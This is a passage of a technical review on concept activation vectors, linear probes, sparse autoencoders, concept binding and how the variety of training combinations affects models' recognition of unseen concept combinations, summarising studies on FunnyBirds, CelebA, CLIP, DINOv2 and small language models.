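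The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, while the directions for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a standard probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. However, a horse probe could mistake a cow in a field for a horse because of the field or because cows look like horses, and the test doesn't separate these explanations. The first probe also selected the training images for the second, so some similarity between their directions was inevitable. The 74% still shows that a probe can do well on an ordinary test without being trained on any examples of its concept.

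### How a correlated concept tilts the direction

A simple way to find a CAV is to take the average activation of images with the concept and subtract the average of images without it. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, use a method that gives this same direction when the labels are yes or no. Suppose that concepts $A$ and $B$ each add their own vector, $u_A$ or $u_B$, to the activations. The difference between the averages for $A$ is then

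$$d_A = u_A + \big[P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)\big]\, u_B.$$

If the concepts are independent, the bracket is zero and the CAV points along $u_A$. Otherwise, the CAV tilts towards $B$, or away from $B$ if the two concepts rarely occur together.

Erogullari and colleagues generated a version of FunnyBirds in which 70% of the birds with a given beak had one particular tail. The tail paired with the first beak also appeared on 15% of the birds with other beaks, so the bracketed difference is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. Ignoring the other beaks and tails, the direction for the first beak contains more than half of the vector for that tail.

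A tilt of this size does not necessarily cause wrong readings. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ have length 1 and are at right angles, a bird with both parts scores 1.55, one with only the beak scores 1, one with only the tail scores 0.55, and one with neither scores 0. A threshold between 0.55 and 1 still classifies all four correctly, but it leaves less room for noise than with an untilted direction. If the beak and tail always appear together, the bracket is 1, and a bird with only the beak gets the same score as one with only the tail.

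The researchers found the same problem in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, where people with blond hair rarely wear neckties. In example images, they used layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the "blond hair" score back to the pixels, and found that the necktie counted as evidence against blond hair. Blond hair also counted as evidence against a necktie.

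Probes that minimise classification error are also biased towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, trace this bias to the usual penalty on large weights. In their artificial data, the misleading feature is five times as large as the genuine one, so a probe can get the same score from the misleading feature with one fifth of the weight. Because the penalty depends on the squared weight, it is then only one twenty-fifth as large.

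Whitening the activations first, by rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions, removes this advantage. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, whitening raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a text dataset. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the misleading cue being the one that varies most. Their benchmarks also include rare examples of the unusual combinations in training, so they don't test unseen ones.

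### Forcing the directions apart

Erogullari and colleagues tried to remove the tilt by fitting all the CAVs together and penalising any pair that wasn't at right angles:

$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha \,\lVert C C^\top - I \rVert_F^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for finding the concepts. Each row of $C$ is a CAV of length 1, so $CC^\top$ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. The second term adds up the squared differences between $CC^\top$ and the identity matrix $I$, and is zero only if all the CAVs are at right angles to one another.

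The method made the CAVs almost perfectly orthogonal on both datasets, and average detection stayed nearly as good as before, as measured by AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. Detection changed unevenly across concepts, with "Pale Skin" improving most and "Young" worsening most. When $\alpha$ was too large, detection collapsed, because the penalty favours any set of perpendicular directions, whether or not they match the concepts. The method also needs a layer with many more dimensions than there are concepts.

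The orthogonal CAVs were better for changing one concept at a time. Using the original "necktie" CAV to add a tie to generated faces sometimes added moustaches and glasses too. The orthogonal CAV added the tie with much less effect on the rest of the face.

In a more controlled test, they put a timestamp on 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others, so that the network learned to use it as a cue for blond hair. They also added a white box to half the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the original timestamp direction from the activations made the network slightly more accurate when every image had a timestamp, but clearly less accurate on ordinary images. Removing the orthogonal direction instead gave good accuracy on both.

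Concepts interfered less with each other in these tests, but no combination was withheld from training. Right angles between concept directions also aren't always the correct target. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) calculated concept directions for CLIP from labelled images of simple coloured shapes. The directions for a colour and a shape were roughly at right angles, but those for two colours were not. By default, the orthogonality loss separates "blond hair" from "black hair" as strongly as it separates "blond hair" from "necktie", although it can be weighted towards chosen pairs.

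In the earlier study, Stein and colleagues also tested whether extracted concepts can be combined. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to extract directions for "white birds" and "small birds" from CLIP's representations of CUB. Adding the two did not give a direction for small white birds. Their own method finds a separate subspace for each attribute, such as colour, and removes it from the data before looking for the next.

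To compare methods, they measured how well the scores for single concepts predicted combinations, where 1 is perfect. Their method scored 1.000 on the coloured shapes. On a subset of CUB it scored 0.648, slightly below principal component analysis (0.663) and well below directions calculated from the labels (0.808). CLIP's representations of real birds therefore contained directions that combined better than those either method found.

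### Sparse autoencoders and superposition

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for concepts without using labeled examples. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of which are zero. Its decoder has one direction for each feature and rebuilds the activation by multiplying each active feature's direction by its strength and adding the results. These directions are together called the dictionary. Training reduces the rebuilding error while keeping the number of active features small. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

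The feature list is longer than the activation vector because networks seem to represent more concepts than they have activation dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The concept directions can't all be at right angles, so each one overlaps with some of the others. Superposition can still work if only a few concepts are present in any one input.

SAEs learn without labels, but correlations between concepts can still distort their features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single feature on data containing two concepts. The second concept appeared in 20% of the cases that contained the first, and never without it. The learned direction contained about a quarter as much of the second concept as of the first, because this mixture reduced the average reconstruction error. An SAE with one feature per concept learned both correctly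 when they were correlated but each sometimes appeared without the other. On Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, wider SAEs mixed concepts less, but even those with 65,536 features still mixed them to some extent.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, compared probes and SAEs on sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They varied how strongly two values, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated in training. Using activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, they found that the probes' ability to identify the concepts held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then declined. The probes still outperformed the SAEs up to a correlation of 0.9. One SAE variant, trained on the differences between paired sentences, was about equally accurate at every correlation. Only the results at a correlation of 1 test unseen combinations,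 because at lower correlations the rare combinations still appeared in training.

Mueller and colleagues also turned up the feature most closely associated with each concept. This changed the intended concept and usually several unrelated ones. For one common type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the intended change was on average about a quarter as large as all the unrelated changes combined. Turning up two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so each feature was affecting several concepts by itself rather than interfering with the other. A feature that detects a concept well can therefore still change other concepts when it is turned up.

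### Linearly encoded but not linearly readable

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested probes and SAEs directly on unseen combinations. It used artificial activations, so the true concepts and their directions are known. The smallest case has three concepts, with strengths $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ between 0 and 1, and two are active at a time. The training data pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, and the test data pair concept 1 with concept 3. The task is to tell whether $z_1$ is above 0.5.

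The activations have only two dimensions, so this is a small case of superposition. To see what goes wrong, we can place the three concept directions evenly around a circle:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

The activation is $y = z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + z_3 w_3$. The concepts are linearly encoded, since each adds its own direction in proportion to its strength. No information is lost either, because the three directions divide the plane into three sectors, and a point between $w_1$ and $w_3$ can only come from concepts 1 and 3.

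A linear probe for concept 1 has to ignore concept 2, which varies in the training data, so its weight vector must be at right angles to $w_2$. In a plane, that leaves only one line to choose from. With the weights $r = (1, 1/\sqrt{3})$, the score is

$$r \cdot y = z_1 - z_3.$$

With a threshold of 0.5, this probe makes no errors in training, because concepts 1 and 3 are never active together. When they appear together with strengths $z_1 = 0.9$ and $z_3 = 0.6$, for example, the score is 0.3 and the probe wrongly puts concept 1 below 0.5. If all strengths are equally likely, the probe misses three quarters of the cases where $z_1$ is above 0.5, and its accuracy on the new pair is 62.5%.

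No other linear probe can solve all three pairs, because it would have to be perpendicular to both $w_2$ and $w_3$, and no direction in the plane is. The concepts therefore can't be read linearly, even though they are encoded linearly.

With a third activation dimension, a suitable probe could exist, but the training pairs wouldn't force a probe to learn it. In these pairs, concept 3 is absent whenever concept 1 is present, so a probe could still use concept 3 as evidence against concept 1, an ordinary co-occurrence shortcut. The two-dimensional probe's failure is different, since even adding the missing pair to its training data wouldn't make it accurate on all three.

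The alternative is sparse inference. Given a dictionary $W$ whose columns are the concept directions, it searches separately for each activation for a short list of strengths $h$ that rebuilds it:

$$\min_h \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - W h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

The first term measures the rebuilding error, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. This search does not depend on which concepts appeared together in training, so with the right dictionary a new pair is no harder than a familiar one. An SAE's encoder, by contrast, is a fixed function fitted to the combinations seen in training.

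Reading concepts linearly also takes many more dimensions than sparse inference. For a million concepts with 100 active at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that sparse inference needs about 920 activation dimensions and a linear probe about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,096. These estimates leave out constant factors. In the researchers' experiments, sparse inference needed about twice as many dimensions as their formula gives, but doubling 920 would still fit within 4,096.

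### Finding the dictionary is the hard part

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then used between 50 and 10,000 concepts. In training, concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list, and in testing it appeared only with concepts from the second half. Sparse inference with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on the new combinations regardless of the number of concepts, so the activations contained enough information to solve the task.

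For a real network, nobody knows the true dictionary. The researchers therefore also tested a classical method that learns one by alternately estimating the strengths and improving the directions. With up to 500 concepts, the method was 92% accurate on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With more concepts, it fell behind the probe. A classifier that used the SAE's features instead of the raw activations had no consistent advantage at any size.

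An SAE could fail because its encoder picks the wrong features or because its dictionary contains the wrong directions. To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with sparse inference, then measured the correlation between the resulting features and the true concepts. For most SAEs, the correlation stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while the classical method, which learns its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95. Sparse inference worked well with the true dictionary but badly with the SAE's, so the dictionary was the main problem.

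The directions support this. With 100 concepts, the classical method's directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true ones, and most SAEs did worse. With 5,000 concepts, both methods reached only about 0.2 to 0.35. This poor match explains why the classical method lost its advantage over the probe. It did about equally badly on familiar and new combinations, which suggests that it had failed to find the concepts rather than tied them to particular partners.

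But the encoders were also part of the problem. With 5,000 concepts, 10 of them active, one standard SAE activated about 120 features, and only about 1% of those were correct. With 100 concepts, a TopK SAE, which always keeps a fixed number of features, learned a good dictionary (cosine similarity 0.93). Sparse inference with that dictionary matched the true concepts at about 0.87 on new combinations. The TopK SAE's own features reached only about 0.35 to 0.45 in a similar test on familiar combinations, so the encoder seems to have been the larger problem in this case.

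More data helped the classical method but not the SAEs. With 100 concepts, the classical method's match with the true concepts rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. Two types of SAE levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and a third got worse.

### What the language-model tests leave open

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also applied the methods to real activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using eight text-classification datasets. On Pythia-70M, a classifier using the learned dictionary was 92.4% accurate, compared with 92.2% for both the SAE and a probe on the raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, the averages were 95.8% for the learned dictionary, 95.6% for the probe and 94.6% for the SAE.

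These tests show that sparse inference is practical on a real language model and slightly more accurate on familiar kinds of text. They don't show whether it copes better with new combinations of concepts, because they withheld no combinations. The researchers say no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text.

A small experiment in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) comes closer. The method gives each labelled concept its own block of features. The training data were about 1,500 text prompts for an image generator, chosen so that some concepts never appeared together. Recombining the blocks then produced feature lists that were not in the training data. This tests whether the blocks can build a new combination, which is a different task from detecting one in an unfamiliar input.

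### Which concepts belong together

A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere contains the same four concepts as one of a blue cube and a red sphere, so recognising the concepts isn't enough to tell the two apart. A model also has to match each colour to its shape, which is called binding. Poor binding could explain why vision-language models often chose the replaced attribute on SUB.

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) distinguishes recognizing concepts, such as "red" and "cube", from recognizing objects, such as "red cube". It finds that CLIP represents a scene with two objects roughly as the sum of two object vectors. Subtracting the parts that represent single concepts reduced a probe's accuracy on concepts from 94% to 5%, but its accuracy on objects only from 96% to 85%. CLIP's image representations therefore contain information about which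 concepts belong to the same object.

To test whether this information follows a general rule, the researchers trained a small network to predict CLIP's representation of a scene from a list of its objects' colours, shapes and other concepts, then tested it on scenes made only of held-out objects. Once the training data covered more than 30% of the possible objects, the predicted representations gave over 80% accuracy on concepts. For CLIP's image representations, accuracy on objects never exceeded 20%.

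This result shows that CLIP's representation of one object is hard to work out from its representations of others. It doesn't measure how well CLIP handles unseen combinations, because the held-out objects were new to the small network but not necessarily to CLIP. Uselis and colleagues suggest that CLIP has in effect memorised particular objects, which would make it hard for its image and text encoders to produce matching representations of a new one.

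They then trained similar models from scratch on artificial scenes, where they could control which objects appeared. All test objects were new combinations of familiar concepts. The models needed to train on many more combinations to recognise new objects than to recognise the concepts in them. With 400 possible objects, training had to cover about half of them for high accuracy, but with 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. In the largest setting, with 125,000 possible objects, raising coverage from 30% to 40% improved object recognition from below chance to nearly perfect.

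The models that succeeded did more than add up concept vectors. Addition gives both of the scenes described above the same representation, because

$$(u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}}) + (u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{sphere}}) = (u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{cube}}) + (u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{sphere}}).$$

Multiplying the vectors for "red" and "cube" element by element gives a result that depends on the pair, so the two scenes no longer have the same representation. Among about 500 trained models, a formula with such products most accurately predicted the representations of those that recognised new objects best. The same formula recovered single concepts from CLIP's representations but almost no objects.

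Most of these models received scenes as lists of symbols, but Uselis and colleagues found similar results with encoders trained on pixels, including on noisy and partly hidden objects. All the scenes were artificial because they knew of no real dataset that covers enough combinations for this test.

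## How varied must the training combinations be?

As the toy bird example showed, new combinations expose a co-occurrence shortcut that more photographs of the same combinations would leave hidden. We therefore need to distinguish the variety of the training data (how many different combinations it contains) from its quantity (how many images it contains).

### More images or more combinations

In their 2025 study of data scaling, Uselis and colleagues varied the two separately. Each image has two labelled concepts with $n$ possible values each, and every value appears in training with exactly $k$ values of the other concept. With $n = 10$ and $k = 2$, for example, training covers 20 of the 100 combinations. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on several sets of artificial images, such as coloured digits, and tested it on the remaining combinations. They made the test as easy as they could,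 even using test-set scores to choose the best version of each model.

With $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, the models were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but their accuracy on digits fell by about 78% when the combinations were new. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one concept fell by only 3% to 17%. Heidemann and colleagues found a similar pattern with a torus and an icosphere, where the network kept recognising one shape but not the other.

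Quadrupling the number of training images, to as many as 120,000, left accuracy on new combinations 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. This was almost inevitable because the experiment used $k = 1$, meaning that each colour appeared with only one shape, so the colour and shape labels coincided on every training image. Outputs trained on identical labels tend to give the same answer, and at most one of them can be right on a new combination.

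Other comparisons in the study are more informative. On MPI3D, a set of real photographs of simple objects, adding images with $k = 2$ didn't help, but adding combinations did. On artificial shapes with 13 of 14 partners covered, doubling the data from 60,000 to 120,000 images lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on new combinations from 66.0% to 57.3%. On coloured digits, ResNet-50 reached 66.0% when each value had 4 of its 10 possible partners and 95.1% when it had 8, with 60,000 images both times.

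### Working out a missing combination

New combinations are easy if the representation is additive, meaning that the beak and the tail each contribute a fixed vector:

$$f(\text{beak}, \text{tail}) = u(\text{beak}) + v(\text{tail}).$$

Take two beaks, $a$ and $a'$, and two tails, $b$ and $b'$. If training covers every pair except $a'$ with $b'$, the missing representation follows from the other three:

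$$f(a', b') = f(a', b) + f(a, b') - f(a, b).$$

The first two terms contain the right beak and the right tail, plus one unwanted $u(a)$ and one unwanted $v(b)$, which the third term removes. Here is the same calculation for a single number, a score that is positive when the model reports a pointed tail:

| | forked tail | pointed tail |
|---|---|---|
| **hooked beak** | −2 | 3 |
| **cone beak** | −1 | unseen |

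The missing score is $-1 + 3 - (-2) = 4$, so the model correctly predicts a pointed tail. The beak shifts the score by a fixed amount, which isn't enough to change the answer.

Now add an interaction term $w(a, b)$ that depends on the pair. The calculation is then wrong by

$$w(a', b') - w(a', b) - w(a, b') + w(a, b).$$

Suppose $w$ is zero for the three familiar pairs and −5 for the cone beak with the pointed tail. The true score is −1 and the model classifies the tail as forked. No training image contains this pair, so the training loss is the same whether $w$ is 0 or −5 for that pair.

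Interactions between concepts can come from the network, which may have learned a single feature for a familiar pair, or from the concepts themselves. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found an example of the second kind in image generators trained on simple shapes. A circle and a triangle with the same radius setting cover different areas, so the meaning of "size" depends on the shape. Even when training included 75% of the combinations, the generators drew the right size for only 72% of new size–shape pairs. Most of the errors were triangles drawn about 8% too large.

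A model can handle some interactions between concepts if its training covers the pairs that interact. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analyse tasks in which a context cue determines which of two features matters. If each cue has appeared with each feature in training, a new pair of features causes no problem, because the answer is a sum of terms that each depend on a familiar pair. If a cue appears with a feature for the first time, training has not determined one of those terms.

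Another way to handle interactions is to assume that they are simple. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) points to matrix completion, which fills in a table's missing entries by assuming that the table has low rank, meaning that a few row and column patterns generate all of it. The observed entries alone are not enough to prove that the missing ones fit those patterns.

### Which combinations have to be present

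In the additive case, one complete row and one complete column of the grid are enough to work out the rest. That is $2n - 1$ combinations out of $n^2$, or 19 out of 100 for ten beaks and ten tails.

Other arrangements also work if they link all the values. To check this, we can draw a dot for each beak and each tail, and a line for each combination in training. The training combinations determine the missing ones if and only if a path connects every pair of dots. For example, two beaks might appear only with two tails, and two other beaks only with two other tails. Every value has two partners, but adding a vector to both beaks in the second group and subtracting it from both of its tails would change the combinations between the groups without changing any training image.

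*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) calls this condition connected support. It adds to the more obvious requirement that every value occur somewhere in training, which *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) calls compositional support.

The best-known result of the 2025 study by Uselis and colleagues is a theorem about the same situation. If a representation is additive, two combinations per value are enough to train a linear classifier that makes no mistakes on the other $n(n-2)$. The proof uses a particular arrangement, in which value $i$ of the first concept appears with values $i$ and $i+1$ of the second, and the last value wraps round to the first. This ring links all the values, whereas two partners per value would not be enough in the separated groups above. The proof also requires equally many images of each combination,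 and concept vectors independent enough that changing the tail never looks like changing the beak.

One step of the proof is slightly off because it treats the ring's $2n$ equations as independent, when any one of them follows from the rest. The conclusion still holds, because the equations leave only one constant undetermined, and subtracting it from every beak and adding it to every tail changes none of the sums.

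### Why real networks need more than two

The theorem begins with a representation that is already additive. A network trained from scratch has to learn such a representation from the same limited combinations, and this takes far more variety. Uselis and colleagues describe three phases, according to the share of combinations in training:

| Share of combinations | Can a probe find the concepts? | Is the representation additive? | Accuracy on new combinations |
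|---|---|---|---|
| under 10% | poorly (under 80%) | no | about chance |
| roughly 25–75% | yes (100%) | partly | 60–80% |
| over 75% | yes | largely ($R^2$ above 0.8) | above 90% on most datasets |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the representations that a sum of concept vectors reproduces. The researchers trained the probes on examples of every combination, including those the network was not trained on. So in the middle phase, the network's representations contain enough information to identify both concepts in a new combination, but its own classifier, trained on familiar combinations, often identifies them incorrectly.

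The birds in FunnyBirds have five parts with 26 variants in total, so an additive representation would need only 22 well-chosen birds: one starting bird plus one for each alternative variant. Ngo and colleagues trained a joint CBM on 40 classes, or 1.5% of the possible combinations. These classes were not arranged in this way, and the model still misclassified most tails on new classes.

The percentages are not general thresholds, however. In the experiments of Sethi and colleagues, the generators received a shape and a colour and had to draw them. Every model trained on about 15,000 images:

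| Shapes × colours | Share of combinations | Colours seen per shape | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 | 25% | 2 | 38% |
| 4 × 16 | 25% | 4 | 59% |
| 8 × 16 | 25% | 4 | 100% |
| 4 × 8 | 50% | 4 | 90% |
| 4 × 8 | 75% | 6 | 100% |

At the same 25%, accuracy ranged from 38% to 100%. Every model trained on an average of six or more colours per shape reached 100%. Results with few colours per shape varied a lot between training runs, and the 8 × 16 figure comes from a single run, so six is at most a rough guide for these simple pictures. Drawing a requested combination is also a different task from recognising one. But the pattern fits the binding experiments on artificial scenes, where a smaller share of the possible objects was enough when there were more of them.

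This also resolves an apparent disagreement. Redhardt and colleagues conclude that simply scaling up data and model size enables networks to succeed on new combinations. By more data they mean more distinct tasks, each combining a few modules from a fixed set, rather than more examples of the same tasks. The number of training tasks their networks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks did better given enough tasks, although they also had more capacity to memorise. The networks received a description of each task along with the input, so this was not image recognition either.

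### Does pretraining supply the variety?

The training data for CLIP and for DINO, an image network trained without labels, contain far more combinations than any bird dataset. But Uselis and colleagues point out that even LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, has few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as a "tiny seat".

To test whether the pretrained representations were additive, they calculated concept vectors from two combinations per value, as in the theorem, and used them to classify the remaining combinations. The best models exceeded 90% accuracy on some concepts in every dataset, CLIP mainly on colours and DINOv2 mainly on shape, size and orientation, but no model was perfect. On the real photographs of MPI3D, all models were nearly perfect on colour and worse on shape.

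They also trained ordinary probes on the frozen representations. On a set of artificial shapes, accuracy rose steadily as the probe's own training data covered more combinations:

| Probe | 25% of combinations | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, linear | 68% | 78% | 84% | 86% |
| DINOv2, non-linear | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| CLIP, linear | 61% | 70% | 75% | 76% |
| CLIP, non-linear | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |

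Pretrained networks did better than the one trained from scratch, but fitting concept probes to them still requires labelled images of many combinations.

### Is an additive representation necessary?

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask instead what a representation must look like for a classifier trained on some combinations to work on all of them. They assume a fixed network, concepts with two values each, and a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy loss. They require the classifier to be right on every combination and to give exactly the same probabilities when retrained on any other permitted set of combinations.

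Under these assumptions, the representation must be additive, and different concepts must change it in directions at right angles to each other. The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on this loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. If that boundary stays the same for every permitted training set, changing one concept must always shift the representation by the same vector.

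Conversely, if the representation is additive and the concepts are at right angles to each other, this kind of training succeeds on new combinations. A permitted training set can consist of just one starting combination and, for each concept, one example that differs from it only in that concept. For ten yes-or-no concepts, that is 11 combinations out of 1,024.

The word "requires" in the title depends heavily on the condition that probabilities stay identical after retraining. A model that named every new combination correctly, but with slightly different confidence after retraining, would not meet this condition and might not be additive. Uselis and colleagues call the condition an idealisation.

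Real networks only partly fit this description. Across the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, sums of concept vectors explained 40% to 60% of the variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine similarity between directions for different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Probes trained on 10% of the combinations were more accurate on new combinations when the model's representations were more additive. This is a correlation across models, so a generally better network could have both properties without one causing the other.

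### Evidence from concept bottleneck models

Among these studies, only Raman and colleagues directly tested how variety affects CBMs. They trained models on 25% to 100% of the concept combinations in a dataset and measured locality intervention, the largest difference in a concept's score between test images that share the concept's true value. Lower is better. Locality intervention fell as variety increased on all three datasets. With half of the combinations, it was 0.06 on simple pictures of eight shapes and 0.14 on CUB and COCO.

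Removing a combination meant removing every training image that showed it, so training sets with fewer combinations also had fewer images. The eight-shape set has 1,024 training images and 256 possible combinations, so half of the combinations means about 500 images. The improvement could therefore come from more images, more combinations, or both.

The CUB experiment has a second problem. With class-level labels, a combination is in effect a species, so the experiment varied how many species the model saw. Locality intervention would also be zero for a model that recognised each species perfectly and copied its row from the label table, because all images with the same label would get the same score. A low value on CUB therefore doesn't rule out the shortcut. The result on the eight shapes is better evidence, because the shapes are independent and there are no species labels to copy.

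### Variety with the number of images fixed

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, trained models to answer questions about generated scenes of three to six objects. Their main comparison controlled the amount of data by using 40,000 training images at every level of variety. In CLEVRTex, one of their three artificial worlds, shape, size and material give 192 possible objects. Training used 80%, 40% or 20% of these, and the test scenes contained only objects from the 20% never used in training.

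The study compared two ways of representing an image. DINOv2's ordinary representation has 256 vectors for patches of the image. The object-centric one compresses these into seven vectors called slots, ideally one for each object and one for the background. A smaller or larger network then used one of these representations to answer the questions.

| Share of objects in training | DINOv2, larger network | Slots, larger network | DINOv2, smaller network | Slots, smaller network |
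|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.4% | 82.5% | 69.5% | 76.5% |
| 40% | 70.3% | 73.3% | 58.8% | 71.1% |
| 20% | 55.4% | 55.5% | 50.0% | 55.6% |

With the larger network, less varied training data lowered the ordinary representation's accuracy on unfamiliar combinations by 30 points. But accuracy on familiar objects rose, because the models had fewer objects to learn. The least varied training data would therefore have looked best on an ordinary test set. Variety also mattered more than the number of images. With about 16,000 images from the most varied set, nearly all the models matched or beat their own results with 40,000 images from the set with intermediate variety.

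Slots helped the smaller network most, by up to 12 points, but made no difference to the larger one when variety was lowest. They also address a different problem from the one in the bird tests. Slots separate one object from another, but a bird's beak and tail belong to the same object and would share a slot.

Some of the drop would remain even with perfect vision. Kapl and colleagues also gave the question-answering network the true properties of every object. After training on 80% of the objects, it was almost perfect on new ones, but after training on 20%, it reached little more than 80% accuracy at best. A CBM could fail in the same way, because a label predictor that has learned from few combinations may misjudge a new one even when the concept scores are perfect. A fixed ontology avoids this particular problem.

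### Collecting data when nature leaves gaps

No training set can include real photographs of a hummingbird with webbed feet, but this gap does limited harm if needle beaks appear with several kinds of feet and webbed feet with several kinds of beak. It is therefore useful for data collectors to check how many values of other concepts each value appears with. A value that appears with only one value of another concept is the most urgent case. Groups of species whose values never mix are the next priority. Adding one species that shares a beak with one group and a tail with the other helps more than adding hundreds of photographs of either group.

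With a fixed budget, the evidence favours more combinations with fewer images of each. Sethi and colleagues found no consistent gain from adding images of combinations already in the data, across totals of 5,000 to 15,000 images. Labels can also add variety without new photographs. On CUB, labelling each image separately restores the differences between males and females that the majority vote erased.

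Concepts that interact need to appear together in the training data, because other combinations don't reveal the interaction. For example, a large wing can hide part of the tail. To find such pairs, a data collector can withhold some existing combinations and check whether the model identifies both concepts correctly. This test is likely to overestimate accuracy on combinations that never occur in nature, since these may look stranger than any that were withheld.

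If two values only ever occur together, no selection of natural photographs can separate them. The collector can instead create the missing combinations by rendering new images or by erasing and swapping parts in existing photographs. Otherwise, having the model report the pair as one concept, such as "cone beak with fan tail", is more accurate than having it list two concepts that the training data doesn't separate.

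## Which changes to training or architecture have worked?

Only one change has brought the error rate on new combinations close to zero. It gives each concept predictor an image crop around the part it describes and processes that crop in a separate pass through the network. On new classes of computer-generated birds, this lowered certified risk, the share of issued decisions that name the wrong class, from 93% to 0.4%. It helped much less on real traffic signs and birds. Other changes worked less well, or nobody has tested them on new combinations.

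### More weight for rare images

A co-occurrence shortcut persists when few training images contradict it, so one remedy is to give those images more weight in training. Heidemann and colleagues tried this on their generated scenes of solid shapes, training a separate network for each shape and multiplying the loss by a fixed weight whenever an image contained only one of two correlated shapes.

When the correlation between torus and icosphere was 0.88, a weight of 12 raised icosphere accuracy on uncorrelated scenes from 93.4% to 97.0%, removing more than half of the errors. At a correlation of 0.94, a weight of 14 raised it from 71.9% to 80.6%, removing about a third. Gains were similar for cubes that usually appeared with cones.

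At a correlation of 0.94, only about 3% of the images show one shape without the other. Giving these images a weight of 14 raises their share of the total weight to about 30%, but the network still learns from the same 300 or so images in every 10,000. This may be why accuracy stayed below that of networks trained on uncorrelated scenes. The best weight differed from case to case. The weights were compared on the test scenes themselves, so the gains may be slightly overstated. At a correlation of 1, no image shows one shape alone, so weighting cannot help. Heidemann and colleagues present the method as a first result. They tested it with one correlated pair at a time, whereas real datasets have many.

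They also tested separate networks without weighting, on pairs of shapes that always appeared together. This restored accuracy on the other shapes. When cubes always came with toruses, accuracy on the uncorrelated cylinder rose by 21 points, to about 98%. But the separate networks still couldn't tell the two paired shapes apart, because each network's labels fitted either shape equally well.

### Early stopping, weight decay and adversarial training

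Raman and colleagues tried three standard ways of making a network less fragile. Early stopping ends training sooner, weight decay penalises large weights, and adversarial training adds images altered to fool the network. They tested these on simple pictures of two shapes and measured locality leakage, the largest effect that pixels outside a concept's region can have on the concept's score.

No setting combined perfect accuracy with low leakage. Networks trained for 30 or more passes through the data named every shape correctly, but their leakage was at least 0.9. Strong weight decay reduced leakage to 0.5 but also lowered accuracy. After adversarial training, leakage was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on network depth.

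This is weak evidence about unseen combinations, because the two shapes varied independently and the data offered no co-occurrence shortcut to remove.

### Erasing and swapping parts

Ngo and colleagues tested several repairs on new FunnyBirds classes. They first changed the joint CBM's training pictures. Erasing random parts and leaving them out of the loss left the certified risk unchanged at 93%. Replacing a part with one cut from another class lowered the risk to 71%, at 35% coverage.

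We would expect swapping to help more than erasing. Erasing a beak removes a cue to the wing but never makes that cue wrong, so the network can still infer the wing whenever the beak is visible. Swapping adds a new combination to the training data by putting a familiar beak next to a wing it doesn't usually appear with, so inferring the wing from the beak raises the loss. It is unclear why swapping didn't help more. The pasted parts may have looked too artificial, or the network may have needed more of them.

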